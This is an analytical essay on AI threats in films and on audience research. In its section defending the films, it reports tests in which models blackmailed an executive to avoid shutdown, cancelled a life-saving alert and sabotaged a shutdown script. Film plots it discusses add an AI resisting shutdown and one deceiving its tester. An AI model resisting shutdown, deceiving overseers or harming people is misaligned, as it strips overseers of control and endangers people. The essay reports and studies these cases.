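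This is a rough count by one person. Elsewhere in the article Boyd says the dataset has 61 films, and he describes a category for unresolved threats that doesn't appear in the totals. Some of his classifications are debatable. He treats the threat in the first *Terminator* as averted, "sort of", although the film shows a future in which a nuclear war has already killed most people. Reclassifying a few such films would not change the overall pattern, but it could noticeably change the share that end in doom.

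In *Untold AI* (2018), Chris Noessel, a designer who writes about the technology in science fiction, examined whether films convey experts' concerns about AI. He listed about 120 films, series and episodes, starting from a workshop in Norway and adding titles from Wikipedia and IMDb. He then identified what each story implied people should do about AI and ranked the 35 resulting messages by frequency. The most common was that AI will be a useful servant, followed by evil people using AI for evil ends and AI seeking to subjugate humanity. The message that AI will simply be evil came seventh. The messages closest to misalignment were much rarer, namely that AI will pursue its goal by unreasonable means (23rd), resist changes to a harmful goal (25th) and interpret instructions in surprising ways (26th).

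Noessel also compared the messages with manifestos and books by people who work on AI, and found that 12 matched none of their recommendations. These included the claims that AI is inherently evil and that it can suddenly become sentient without explanation. The sentience message was the tenth most common in the survey. He called the tagging "much more of a craft than a science", and some of his judgements are now out of date. For example, he thought the legal status of AI systems was of little interest to scientists because human-level AI was a long way off, which is a weaker reason in 2026.

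Mickael Peiro, Pierre Loup and Jeremy Aroles avoided choosing categories in advance for *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (2025) by using software to group passages with similar vocabulary from 565 pages of synopses of 113 films. The largest group, which they named "antagonist", made up 27% of the classified text. It contained words such as "gun", "shoot", "door" and "run", and came mostly from the *Terminator* films. Two groups about AI as a system of rules or as part of the state, which included *The Matrix* and *Colossus*, together made up 20%. These are shares of text, so long synopses and franchises count for more, but they suggest that films spend more time on chases than on institutions.

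The films also give most of their machines bodies. Robots made up about 74% of the AIs in Noessel's survey. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of the 134 top-rated science fiction films on IMDb, in which 74 of 108 robots were humanoid and 68 of those could interact at close to human level. For *Visions of AI in Popular Culture* (2023), students at SWPS University in Warsaw coded the themes of 51 films and 22 series episodes, and recorded the humanising of machines nearly twice as often as any other theme. They chose popular titles and did not aim for a representative sample, but their result is consistent with the other two surveys.

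### Six films and their threat models

Counts of endings and bodies say little about a story's threat model, so the table takes six well-known cases apart.

| Film and machine | What it wants | Why it turns harmful | Body | Who built it, and under what pressure | What stops it | Nearest threat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2001: A Space Odyssey*: HAL 9000 | To complete its mission | Officials gave it conflicting orders, and the crew plan to disconnect it | None, but it runs the ship | Engineers serving a secretive US space programme | An astronaut removes its memory units, after four deaths | Misalignment |
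| *Colossus: The Forbin Project*: Colossus | To prevent war | It decides that peace requires ruling people, and it controls the missiles | None | US scientists, in the Cold War arms race | Nothing | Misalignment, encouraged by a race |
| *The Terminator*: Skynet | To survive | It becomes self-aware and treats all people as a threat | A network that sends out robots | A contractor, for the US military | Human fighters, decades after a nuclear war | Misalignment |
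| *Ex Machina*: Ava | To escape | Its maker keeps it locked up and intends to replace it | Humanlike robot | A technology billionaire, working in secret | Nothing | Misalignment |
| *M3GAN*: M3GAN | To protect one child | It treats anyone who upsets the child as a danger | Doll | A toy designer, hurrying to beat a cheaper rival | The designer and the child destroy it, though the ending hints at a copy | Misalignment, encouraged by commercial haste |
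| *Mission: Impossible* (2023, 2025): the Entity | To control information, then to outlast humanity | The films hardly explain | None, but it has human followers | The US government, as a cyberweapon | The hero's team trap it in a storage device | A race between states |

HAL, in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, comes closest to what safety researchers worry about. Kubrick's film only hints at the reason for HAL's behaviour, but Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name explains it in full. Engineers designed HAL to process information without distorting it, and officials then ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts who were awake. HAL cannot do both and starts to make errors. When the astronauts decide to disconnect it, HAL kills to protect the mission. In the researchers' threat model, too, different people give a system incompatible instructions, it resolves the conflict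 in a way none of them intended, and it resists being switched off because that would prevent it from finishing its task. The obvious safeguards are to test the instructions together and to keep the off switch out of the machine's reach.

Colossus doesn't malfunction. Its makers give it control of the nuclear arsenal and seal it inside a mountain so that nobody can tamper with it. It finds a Soviet counterpart, joins forces with it and enforces peace by threatening to launch missiles. Gizmodo's *10 Fictional AI, Ranked by How Likely They Are to Kill Us All* (2023) remarks that it is never entirely clear whether Colossus is wrong that humanity can't manage its own affairs. The film shows well how an objective that sounds good can go wrong, and why people under pressure remove their own means of control. It is less realistic about speed, because Colossus becomes far more capable within days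 of being switched on.

The doll in *M3GAN* is a simpler case of the same problem. Its designer tells it to protect her orphaned niece from physical and emotional harm, without saying what it may not do, and the firm is too rushed to test it properly. The doll then kills a dog, a bully and a neighbour. Peter Scott and Roman Yampolskiy give older examples in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019). In Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots keep people safe by leaving them nothing to do.

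*The Terminator* is further from the threat models because Skynet suddenly becomes conscious, and no threat model needs a computer to become conscious, let alone overnight. Skynet's motive is more plausible. In the 1991 sequel, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it starts a nuclear war to stop them. Many safety researchers argue that a capable system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, even without hating people, since it could not achieve the goal otherwise. AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), does hate people, and keeps the last five humans alive in order to torture them. None of the main threat models includes a motive like AM's.

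Ava's escape in *Ex Machina* illustrates deception during a test well. Its maker wants to see whether it can manipulate a visitor into helping it get out, and it does, then leaves the visitor locked in. The lone genius in a remote house is less plausible, since no colleague, rival or regulator has any part in the story. The *Mission: Impossible* films barely explain what their AI, the Entity, wants, but they show convincingly that nobody shuts it down early because every government hopes to own it.

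Noessel, who scored films against his experts' concerns, also rated several of these highly. He gave a film one point for each message that matched an expert recommendation, subtracted five for each myth, and multiplied the total by the film's Rotten Tomatoes review score. *Colossus* came third, *2001* fourth, *Ex Machina* sixth and *The Terminator* eighth. Multiplying by the review score favours well-reviewed films over merely accurate ones, so the exact order means little. First place went to *Person of Interest*, a television series about rival surveillance systems, which had five years to develop its plot.

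None of the six films is mainly about the gradual loss of human influence or about present harms. These are hard to dramatise because they have no decisive moment or villain. E. M. Forster dramatised the gradual loss of influence in "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people live underground and depend on a vast machine they no longer know how to repair. They don't have to fight the machine, and they die when it breaks down.

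Another weakness is how easily the films let people switch AI off. In three of the six films, somebody ends the danger by disabling one object. Verdict describes an even simpler ending in *T.I.M.* (2023), in which the heroine stops a household robot with a safe phrase. The blogger onepercentrule argues in *The Skynet Fallacy* that such scenes are reassuring because they suggest control is centralised and reversible, whereas real AI systems spread responsibility across suppliers, data and institutions. The criticism is a little too strong, because a company can switch off the servers that run its own model, and researchers have good reasons to make sure this remains possible. Switching a model off gets much harder once somebody has copied it elsewhere, or once banks and hospitals cannot work without it.

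### The distortion objection

The distortion objection holds only if stories misdescribe the risk from AI, audiences adopt the misdescription, and policy or research suffers as a result. Its supporters usually argue mostly for the first of these claims.

People who think AI risk is grave and people who think it fanciful agree that real systems are unlike the humanoid machines in films. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute says in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that real systems have "no malevolence" and no human intent. Christoph Endres and Frederic Frieß, in *Fiction meets fact*, likewise contrast the humanlike emotions and intentions of screen robots with the difficulty of building intelligent machines.

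People who expect superintelligence to be dangerous think films make the machine too easy to beat, because it monologues, misses its shots and loses to a hero with simple tools. Sceptics think films make it too capable. *thinking intelligently about machine intelligence*, an essay in The Wire, calls fears of a machine takeover crude, finds them in *2001*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, and compares predictions of human-level AI to the repeated promises of nuclear fusion. That comparison is less convincing now than when the essay was written. Altmeyer and colleagues argue more carefully that words such as "intelligence" and "learning" have narrow meanings among specialists and much more human ones for everybody else, partly because of films. They want researchers to put claims of human-like AI through severe tests.

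Researchers disagree about whether negative portrayals of AI cause public fear. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) reviews studies that attribute the fear to these portrayals, and others that find most viewers can tell a film from a forecast.

For the third premise, Cave and Dihal argue that perceptions quite detached from the technology can influence how people develop, deploy and regulate AI. That is plausible, but examples are scarce. In a commentary in the Warsaw students' report, Anna Mazgal, the executive director of Wikimedia Europe, wondered whether proposals to ban social scoring and predictive policing in the European Union rested on evidence, or on enough members of the European Parliament having seen *RoboCop*. The law that the Union adopted in 2024 does not much resemble a film plot, as most of its detailed requirements concern present harms from uses such as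 recruitment, credit scoring and policing.

Some critics fear that films about rebellious machines draw attention away from AI's immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation. Gomstyn and Jonker, a writer and an editor at IBM, raise a similar worry in *Modern solutions could save the day in many AI disaster films*, though IBM sells AI and has an interest in keeping customers from associating it with dangerous machines in films. The best evidence against the distraction argument comes from research on news rather than fiction. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 British and American participants. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. The study does not show how legislators or research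 funders divide their time and money, so these narratives could still distract them.

### Fictional evidence and metaphor

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, made one of the best-known arguments against using films in this debate. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complained that discussions of AI kept turning to *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* as if they were historical cases. The writer of a film decides what happens, so the outcome is not evidence of what would happen in reality. Each specific detail also makes a story more vivid and easier to believe but less likely to come true, because it is one more thing that could turn out differently.

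Yudkowsky thought that films could mislead even people who don't believe them. Psychologists have found that people estimating a quantity tend to start from whatever number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, and adjust too little. In the same way, someone who says that AI will not be like *The Terminator* is still starting from the film. The discussion then becomes a choice between killer robots and no problem at all, which leaves out the many other ways things could go wrong.

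The argument applies equally to hopeful stories. The Future of Life Institute has sponsored competitions for hopeful fiction, including one for television scripts about fair uses of AI, partly to steer people away from the Terminator. A winning script in which AI serves a whole town equally is no better evidence about the future than a disaster story. Javorsky argues that people cannot reduce risks or pursue futures they have never imagined. That is a good reason to write such stories, provided nobody uses them as forecasts.

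The political scientist Isabella Hermann thinks the underlying mistake is reading films as forecasts. In *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2023), she argues that science fiction writers create drama for human audiences, and that their humanlike machines are mostly metaphors for human concerns. On this reading, the replicants of *Blade Runner*, manufactured workers hunted by the police, raise questions about slavery and what makes somebody a person, and whether anyone could build one doesn't matter. Hermann blames the people who use such images for science communication, and says the real risks are scoring, surveillance, discrimination and exploitation by governments and companies.

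Hermann's account suits *Blade Runner* and *R.U.R.* better than *Colossus*, whose makers were clearly worried about computers controlling nuclear weapons. A story can also be both metaphorical and literal. *Ex Machina* is interested in men who build women to order, but it also quite literally depicts a system manipulating its tester. Hermann also takes a position in the dispute when she lists the real risks. Somebody who thinks misaligned superintelligence is possible would add it to her list and still accept everything she says about metaphor.

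### The Terminator picture

Campaigners have a more practical complaint, about the images used in news coverage. "Every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it," Javorsky says of the Future of Life Institute's early years. Editors need a picture, and misalignment has no obvious one. The Terminator suggests to readers that the researchers expect an army of robots. Readers who find this silly may dismiss the researchers' claims, which concern software and don't require robots.

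The ridicule objection is narrower than the distortion objection and can be right even if the distortion objection is wrong. It requires only that readers associate the warning with a film they regard as entertainment, even if they adopt no false belief about AI. A survey experiment could test this directly by randomly assigning readers to see the same article with a picture of a Terminator, a photograph of a data centre or no picture.

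The association between AI risk and *The Terminator* may have become less damaging. In the Engagious focus groups, the participants who brought up the film had just heard about the escaped AI model, and they took the danger seriously. When there has been a real incident, the film may help people understand it rather than make it seem absurd.

### In defence of the films

Defenders of fiction point out that AI risk is abstract and that most people need an image before they can discuss it. Chris Weitz, who wrote and directed the horror film *AfrAId*, says in the NZ Herald that villains embody people's fears of technology and that "personifying them is one way of coming to grips with them". HAL gives people a quick way to refer to a machine that politely refuses an order, which would otherwise take a paragraph to explain. The drawback is that people may remember HAL's red eye and calm voice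 but forget its conflicting orders.

The other defence is that some of the plots have turned out to resemble how real systems behave. In 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a series of tests on 16 models from several developers. In one test, the model managed email at a fictional company and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%. In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and most of the models were willing to cancel the emergency alert that would have saved him, much as HAL turns off the life support of its sleeping crew.

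The researchers designed the situations to leave the models few other options, and said they knew of no such case in real use. Claude resorted to blackmail 55% of the time when it wrote in its reasoning that it thought the situation was real, compared with 7% when it wrote that it thought it was in a test. This makes the result harder to dismiss as play-acting, although what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

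Another difficulty is that developers train language models on text that includes a century of stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. An email account that reveals an affair and a five o'clock deadline resembles the opening of a thriller, and a model may simply continue the story. *Scientific American* reports a related result from the MIT Media Lab, where users who expected a chatbot to be manipulative set off a hostile exchange in which it behaved as they expected. If fiction has taught the models to act like HAL, the resemblance is weaker evidence of Kubrick's foresight, and storytellers would have helped to cause the behaviour they warned about.

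Imitation of fiction is a weaker explanation for the results of a simpler test. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 model simple mathematics problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished them. In 79 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown script and kept working. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 runs. The prompt contained no villain, no secret and no threat to replace the model. Palisade favoured the explanation that training had rewarded the model for getting past obstacles to finish its tasks.

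## What audiences take from AI films

Viewers may enjoy a film that misrepresents AI and believe none of it, so the distortion objection also depends on its second premise, that audiences come to believe what films get wrong. Researchers have looked for this influence by asking viewers about it, by comparing people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little, and occasionally by showing people a film. Most measured whether people like or fear AI, which is easier than finding out whether they have a mistaken idea of how it could do harm.

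### Asking viewers what influenced them

Asking people how science fiction has influenced them is the simplest method and the least reliable. For *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Santos, Silva and colleagues (2023) posted a questionnaire in early 2023 on Reddit forums, including some about science fiction and AI. Few people answered, so the researchers sent it to their own contacts. Of the 121 people who replied, 113 said science fiction had influenced their view of AI at least slightly, including 16 who said it had influenced them extremely. The respondents were an unusual group, since 41 had doctorates. But a better sample would not solve the main problem, which is that people are poor judges of where their beliefs came from. Someone who vividly remembers *The Terminator* may blame it for a worry that came from the news, and someone else may have forgotten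 the film that gave them an idea.

For his master's thesis at the University of South Africa, *Portrayals and Perceptions of Cinematic Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Michael Dorfling asked members of online film groups about two films. One was *I, Robot* (2004), in which a central computer uses household robots to try to overthrow humanity. Fifty-seven people who had seen it since 2010 completed the questionnaire. About 53% disagreed that they felt more positive about future AI after the film than before it. Dorfling took this to mean that they felt less positive, but people whose opinion had not changed could also have disagreed. Only 5% said the film had changed their opinion on whether conscious humanoid robots are possible.

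Dorfling concluded that the films affected attitudes immediately after viewing but not for long, and that viewers mostly used them to picture ideas they had acquired elsewhere. The second conclusion is plausible, as 49% of respondents had thought of *I, Robot* at least once when AI came up. There is less evidence that the effect faded, because Dorfling questioned people only once, sometimes years after they had seen the film, and had to compare their current optimism with their memory of how they had felt. The respondents were also mostly male and, by his classification, inclined to be optimistic about technology.

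Viewers of *I, Robot* disagreed about how the film portrayed its robots. Thirty-nine per cent thought it showed the humanoid robots in a positive light, 33% thought it did not, and 28% chose neither answer. The film has both a sympathetic robot, Sonny, and a murderous computer, and viewers could reasonably remember either. A researcher who codes a film as hostile to AI cannot assume that its audience saw it that way.

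### Which stories people know

A larger survey, *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019), presented a nationally representative sample of the UK population with eight common narratives about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. Respondents were most familiar with the narratives about automation, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans. Most of the eight aroused more concern than excitement. When asked what AI was, 42% of respondents gave a plausible definition and 25% thought it meant robots.

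One would expect these results if films had shaped public ideas, but people can also learn about automation from their jobs and about powerful AI from the news. A survey that measures only which ideas people know cannot show where they learned them.

*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey that asked people where they had learned about AI. The researchers, most of them at Google, worked with the polling company Ipsos to question 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. Forty per cent said they had learned about AI from films or television shows, close to the figures for television reports (42%) and social media (45%). Only 13% had learned about it by using products that contain AI. One American respondent asked whether people no longer watched films, and added that with AI "it ALWAYS ends badly".

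The survey is one of the few with large samples outside the West. When asked what feelings the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind, between 30% and 33% of people in Australia, Canada, the United States and France gave worried answers, compared with 21% in Brazil, 14% in South Korea, 11% in Nigeria and 9% in India. Hollywood films about hostile machines might explain some of the difference, but there are other possible explanations. People in poorer countries may expect more from new technology, and the Indian and Nigerian samples over-represented city dwellers. Indian participants are also known for giving answers they think will please. Linking the worry to films would require comparing people in the same country who had and had not learned about AI from films. Kelley and colleagues asked everyone the questions needed for this comparison but did not report it.

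### Comparing heavy and light viewers

Many researchers who make such comparisons start from cultivation, the theory that long exposure to a medium's typical stories shapes beliefs about the real world. If the theory holds for AI, people who watch a lot of science fiction should think differently about AI from people who watch little.

*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac et al., 2022) used focus groups and an online survey to judge whether entertainment is a major influence on how Americans see AI. Among 1,222 respondents, beliefs about AI in entertainment were significantly related to beliefs about AI in reality. The influence could run in either direction. Thinking *The Terminator* is realistic may lead people to fear real AI, but people who already fear real AI are also more likely to call the film realistic.

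An online survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024 measured viewing in more detail. It asked about two technologies that do not yet exist, uploading a human mind to a computer and making other planets habitable. Only mind uploading is close to AI. Participants said how often they watched science fiction, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day, and how absorbed they became in it. After adjusting for age, education, politics and other characteristics, each step up in viewing was associated with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading on a five-point scale. Almost daily viewers would therefore be about 0.9 points more supportive than people who seldom watched, a sizeable gap.

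Absorption did not explain this gap, although people who became more absorbed were more supportive of making other planets habitable. The measure of absorption was crude because anybody who watched less than a few times a month automatically scored zero. Part of absorption's apparent effect may therefore be an effect of watching at all.

Heavy viewers of science fiction were more favourable to mind uploading, which is surprising because the genre does not consistently portray it favourably. One episode of the television series *Black Mirror* reunites two dead lovers in a simulated world, but others show uploaded minds held as servants or tortured. Perhaps even a frightening story makes a technology seem interesting and possible. Or perhaps people enthusiastic about technology watch more science fiction, in which case the stories may not have changed anybody's mind.

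People choose which films they watch, and this can bias any comparison of viewers with non-viewers in either direction. As with documentaries, worried people may choose films about dangerous machines, so viewers could be more worried than other people even if the films had no effect. Selection can also hide a real effect. If the main audience is enthusiasts and the films make them a little more cautious, their opinions may end up close to those of non-viewers. Statistical adjustment removes only differences that the researchers measured, and curiosity about technology is hard to measure.

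### Following the same people over time

Questioning the same people twice helps with this problem, because researchers can account for what each person thought at the start. The best such study is *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, by Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022). They surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. Participants said how often they watched science fiction, followed technology news and talked about new technology. They also said whether they supported developing AI, funding AI research and banning AI altogether, and the researchers combined these answers into a five-point scale of support for AI.

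How much science fiction people watched was not significantly associated with their support for AI in March, or with how that support changed by the autumn. Each step up in viewing was associated with a change in support that was 0.02 points more positive, with a standard error of 0.03. Compared with the lightest viewers, the heaviest viewers could therefore plausibly have become anywhere from about 0.1 points less supportive to about 0.2 points more supportive. Following technology news was more clearly associated with the change. People who followed it almost every day became about 0.3 points more supportive than people who rarely did, perhaps because news about AI was mostly favourable in 2020.

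Science fiction did matter in combination with other habits. Among regular followers of technology news, science fiction fans scored 2.89 on the support scale and people who did not watch it scored 2.30. Among fans, however, those who often talked about technology scored 1.77 and those who never did scored 2.65. Brewer and colleagues suggest that favourable news helps fans dismiss menacing films, whereas conversations tend to dwell on those films. They did not record which films people watched or what they talked about, so both explanations are guesses. Together, the combinations accounted for less than 1% of the variation in support.

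The finding that viewing made no overall difference is important evidence against the idea that science fiction turns its audience against AI, but the question about viewing covered friendly robots as well as hostile ones, and their effects may have cancelled out. A six-month study also can't detect an effect that films had on participants as teenagers, because that effect would already have been part of their opinion in March 2020.

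Another difficulty is that almost everyone has been exposed to these stories. In a 2016 CBS News survey cited by Kelley and colleagues, only 19% had seen none of several AI films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. People who have not seen them may still know the plots from jokes and headlines. If the stories have influenced everyone about equally, comparing heavy viewers with light ones will show little difference, even if the influence has been strong.

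Brewer and colleagues also asked participants what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Eleven per cent named a fictional AI, most often Skynet or the Terminator, and 29% mentioned robots. Only 3% mentioned machines taking over or the end of the world. Films had evidently given the people who named a fictional AI an example, but these people were no less supportive of AI than other participants.

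### Showing people a film

Only an experiment can rule out selection, because the researchers decide who sees what. Experiments on AI fiction are rare, and several have tested images or news stories rather than films. In a University of Delaware thesis, Obozintsev (2018) gave participants differently framed messages about AI. The wording had little effect on their opinions, but their comments suggested that they based their understanding of AI on killer robots from entertainment. Obozintsev randomised the messages, not what people had watched, so these comments are not experimental evidence about films.

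Four of the five researchers behind the American panel study had earlier tested images together with text. Some participants received a text presenting AI as social progress, and others received one presenting it as a Pandora's box, a source of uncontrollable dangers. The accompanying pictures showed either benign helper robots or menacing machines such as Skynet. Support for AI was highest among people who received the hopeful text with benign pictures, and lowest among those who received the alarming text with menacing ones. This suggests that the Terminator pictures people complain about in news articles can strengthen a warning, but the researchers did not measure whether readers thought the warning was silly.

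The best experiment with a whole film is in *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues. They randomly assigned students to watch one of two science fiction films of about the same length and popularity. One was *Robot and Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief befriends the robot that looks after him. The other was *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which has no robot and is about a man who says he has built a time machine. Fifty-six students, on average 21 years old, completed a questionnaire straight after the film and another about 16 days later. The two groups were equally absorbed in their films, so any difference in their answers should come from the films' content.

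Students who had seen the robot said they had a much clearer idea of what service robots are and do. The difference was one point on a five-point scale right after the film and 0.97 points two weeks later. Yet they were not significantly more willing to use such a robot. That difference was 0.16 points at first and 0.12 later, with margins of error of about half a point either way, so the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

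Appel and colleagues argue that the film made students more willing to use a robot indirectly, by giving them a clearer idea of it. Students with a clearer idea also felt that the robot fitted their principles better, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. The researchers calculated that this indirect effect raised willingness by about 0.3 points. Randomisation supports a causal claim only for the first step, from the film to the clearer idea. The other steps are correlations among the students' answers, so people who already liked robots may have answered all the questions more favourably. The calculated gain is also larger than the total difference in willingness between the groups. Either the clearer idea also put some students off, as the researchers suggest, or the calculation is misleading.

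*Robot and Frank* is a gentle film, and Appel and colleagues say that a story about a dangerous technology might have given less favourable results for robots. The finding on clarity bears on the distortion objection because the students rated how clear their idea was, and nobody checked whether it was correct. The film's robot holds a conversation, makes friends and helps its owner, which goes well beyond the service robots of the time. Critics fear that people will leave a film feeling well informed about an invented machine. If a film about dangerous AI has the same effect, its viewers may feel that they understand how AI would go wrong when they understand only the plot.

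### Imagining the worst

Interviews show how people use a film when they think aloud, though they cannot establish causes. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or technology, half in 2021 and 2022 and half between October 2024 and February 2025. Each participant imagined a very good and a very bad future with AI, however unlikely, and separately said what they expected to happen. This procedure separates what people can picture from what they believe, which most surveys mix up.

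The students found bad futures much easier to describe than good ones. They spoke of uprisings, machine dictatorship and people with nothing left to do, and about a third used a film as shorthand. One student's whole description of the worst future was "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were vague or close to the present, with robots doing the washing-up and better health care for everyone. Vicsek and Pinter call this the imagination gap. Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without being prompted, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them. Some had never watched the films they mentioned.

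But few of the students took the films as forecasts. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most of the rest thought it contained some truth but exaggerated it. A typical student thought something like the film plots might happen, but only in 100 or 200 years. The films' relentless gloom made a few students more positive about AI, which is the opposite of the effect that critics fear.

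Students in the second group of interviews, held after ChatGPT had come into wide use, relied less on films. They talked more about what they had seen chatbots do, and about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Some thought the new systems made the old films look more plausible, while others thought using the systems showed how much the films had exaggerated. If experience is replacing fiction as the main source of people's ideas about AI, studies from before 2022 may overstate the influence of films today.

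Vicsek and Pinter worry that people who can vividly imagine AI disasters but not good outcomes will find it hard to discuss what they want from AI, and that remote disasters crowd out present problems. The interviews give only limited support to either worry. The interviewers asked about extreme futures 50 to 100 years away, which encourages answers drawn from films and discourages talk of present problems such as biased software. The sample was small, young and urban, and the study did not compare them with people who grew up without these films. Bad futures may also be easier to describe for reasons unrelated to cinema, since conflict gives a story its shape.

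### Whether audiences adopt the mistakes

At most, these studies show that people take images from films more readily than beliefs. That weakens the simplest form of the distortion objection, which holds that audiences watch *The Terminator* and expect it to come true. A subtler form remains open, because nearly all the researchers measured how favourably people felt towards AI, not what they thought would go wrong. Two people can be equally worried, one about an army of robots and the other about software that hides its goals from its developers. They would probably want different safeguards, but none of these questionnaires would distinguish between them.

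The evidence that audiences pick up the particular mistakes critics complain about is uneven. Films give most of their machines bodies, and a quarter of the UK sample thought that AI meant robots. This is the closest match between a common feature of films and a common misunderstanding, although toys, factories and news photographs could also have produced the misunderstanding. Critics also complain that films present AI as dangerous because it is conscious. Dorfling's respondents said that *I, Robot* had barely changed their minds about conscious machines, but they were enthusiasts reporting on themselves. Nobody seems to have asked viewers whether they believe that a hero can end the danger by disabling one object.

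The research also has gaps in follow-up time and audience. The longest follow-up after a film in any of these studies was 16 days, in the experiment by Appel and colleagues, and that film was friendly rather than frightening. Frightening films have been neglected, with the partial exception of Young and Carpenter's survey experiment on science fiction and autonomous weapons, which concerns only one technology. Surveys such as that of Kelley and colleagues have measured opinion outside the West, and *Cross cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode and colleagues, 2024) compares attitudes to military AI in countries including India and Japan. But no experimenter appears to have shown an AI film to an audience in India, Nigeria or Brazil and measured its effect.

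The second premise is a reasonable suspicion that would not be difficult to test directly. Researchers could randomly assign several hundred people to watch *Colossus*, *The Terminator* or an unrelated film, and ask them a month later to describe in their own words how AI might cause a disaster and what would prevent it. Raters who did not know which film each person had seen could then compare the answers with the main threat models. The premise would have good support if the *Terminator* group mentioned sudden consciousness and armed robots more often than the other groups, and software, testing and commercial pressure less often.

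Even if audiences adopt none of these mistakes, they may dismiss a real concern because it resembles a film plot, as Vicsek and Pinter suggest. Their interviews lend some support to this ridicule objection, since the students tended to place such plots a century or two away. If the objection is right, teaching audiences that films exaggerate could make the problem worse.

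## Films about nuclear war and their measured effects

Researchers seldom have surveys ready when a film comes out. They did for *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, because it was publicised for weeks before the American network ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. Psychologists and political scientists questioned people before and after the broadcast and produced dozens of studies. No AI film has a comparable body of research, so *The Day After* offers the best evidence of how an on-screen warning affects a national audience.

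### A war in Kansas

Brandon Stoddard, the president of ABC Motion Pictures, had the idea for *The Day After* after seeing *The China Syndrome* (1979), a thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant. As Overpeck recounts in *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'* (2012), Stoddard wanted to show what a nuclear war would do to ordinary Americans and leave out the president's bunker. The writer, Edward Hume, and the director, Nicholas Meyer, set the story in Kansas City and the nearby university town of Lawrence, in an area with nuclear missile silos. According to The Nation's *It's Time to Face Up to Our Nuclear Reality*, local people took about 65 of the 80 speaking parts, and thousands more were extras.

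The first hour follows a surgeon, a farming family preparing for a wedding, an airman and several students, while news bulletins report a crisis in Germany. The Soviet Union blockades West Berlin, Western forces try to break through, and the fighting turns nuclear. Then the missiles around Lawrence launch, and the people watching know that Soviet missiles will land within about half an hour. It is never clear which side launched its main attack first. The attack lasts a few minutes on screen, and the rest of the film follows the survivors. The hospital in Lawrence runs out of supplies, the bride-to-be and the airman fall ill from radiation, and squatters kill the farmer on his own land. In the last scene, the dying surgeon finds a stranger camping in the ruins of his house, shouts at him, then collapses into his arms. A closing caption warns that a real attack would probably be worse.

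About 100 million people watched *The Day After*, although some estimates are nearer 80 million. It was on in 46% of American homes with a television, and in 62% of the homes watching anything at that hour. The director, Nicholas Meyer, told *The New York Times* that he had not wanted to "preach to the converted" in cinemas, and hoped to reach somebody waiting for a rerun of *The Flying Nun*, an old comedy.

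ABC called the film apolitical. The Defense Department offered to help if the script blamed the Soviet Union for the war, and the filmmakers refused. They also cut a reference to the American Pershing missiles about to be deployed in West Germany. However, Hume's published list of sources consisted of works by opponents of nuclear weapons and official reports on the damage a war would do. Meyer told journalists that ABC was spending millions of dollars to call President Reagan a liar. He was referring to the administration's reassurances about surviving a nuclear war, such as one defence official's claim that people could shelter in holes covered with doors and earth if there were "enough shovels to go around".

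### The row before the broadcast

The keenest users of the film were activists in the nuclear freeze movement, which wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. Hundreds of thousands had marched for it in New York in June 1982, but the Senate had recently rejected a freeze resolution, and the movement needed something to rally around. Activists obtained copies of the film before the broadcast, organised viewing parties and sent out discussion kits. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' campaign group, appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the day of the broadcast. Another group set up a telephone number, 800-NUCLEAR, for viewers wanting to know what to do. ABC refused to carry that group's advertisement during the film or for 48 hours afterwards.

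Conservatives complained that the film would frighten Americans into weakening their defences. The television preacher Jerry Falwell demanded equal airtime for supporters of deterrence, and William Rusher, the publisher of *National Review*, urged viewers to boycott companies that advertised during the film. ABC kept its advertisers' names secret, ran the commercials before the attack, and reportedly sold 30-second slots for less than its original price of $135,000. Psychiatrists and teachers warned parents not to let young children watch, and the federal emergency agency took on extra staff in case of distress.

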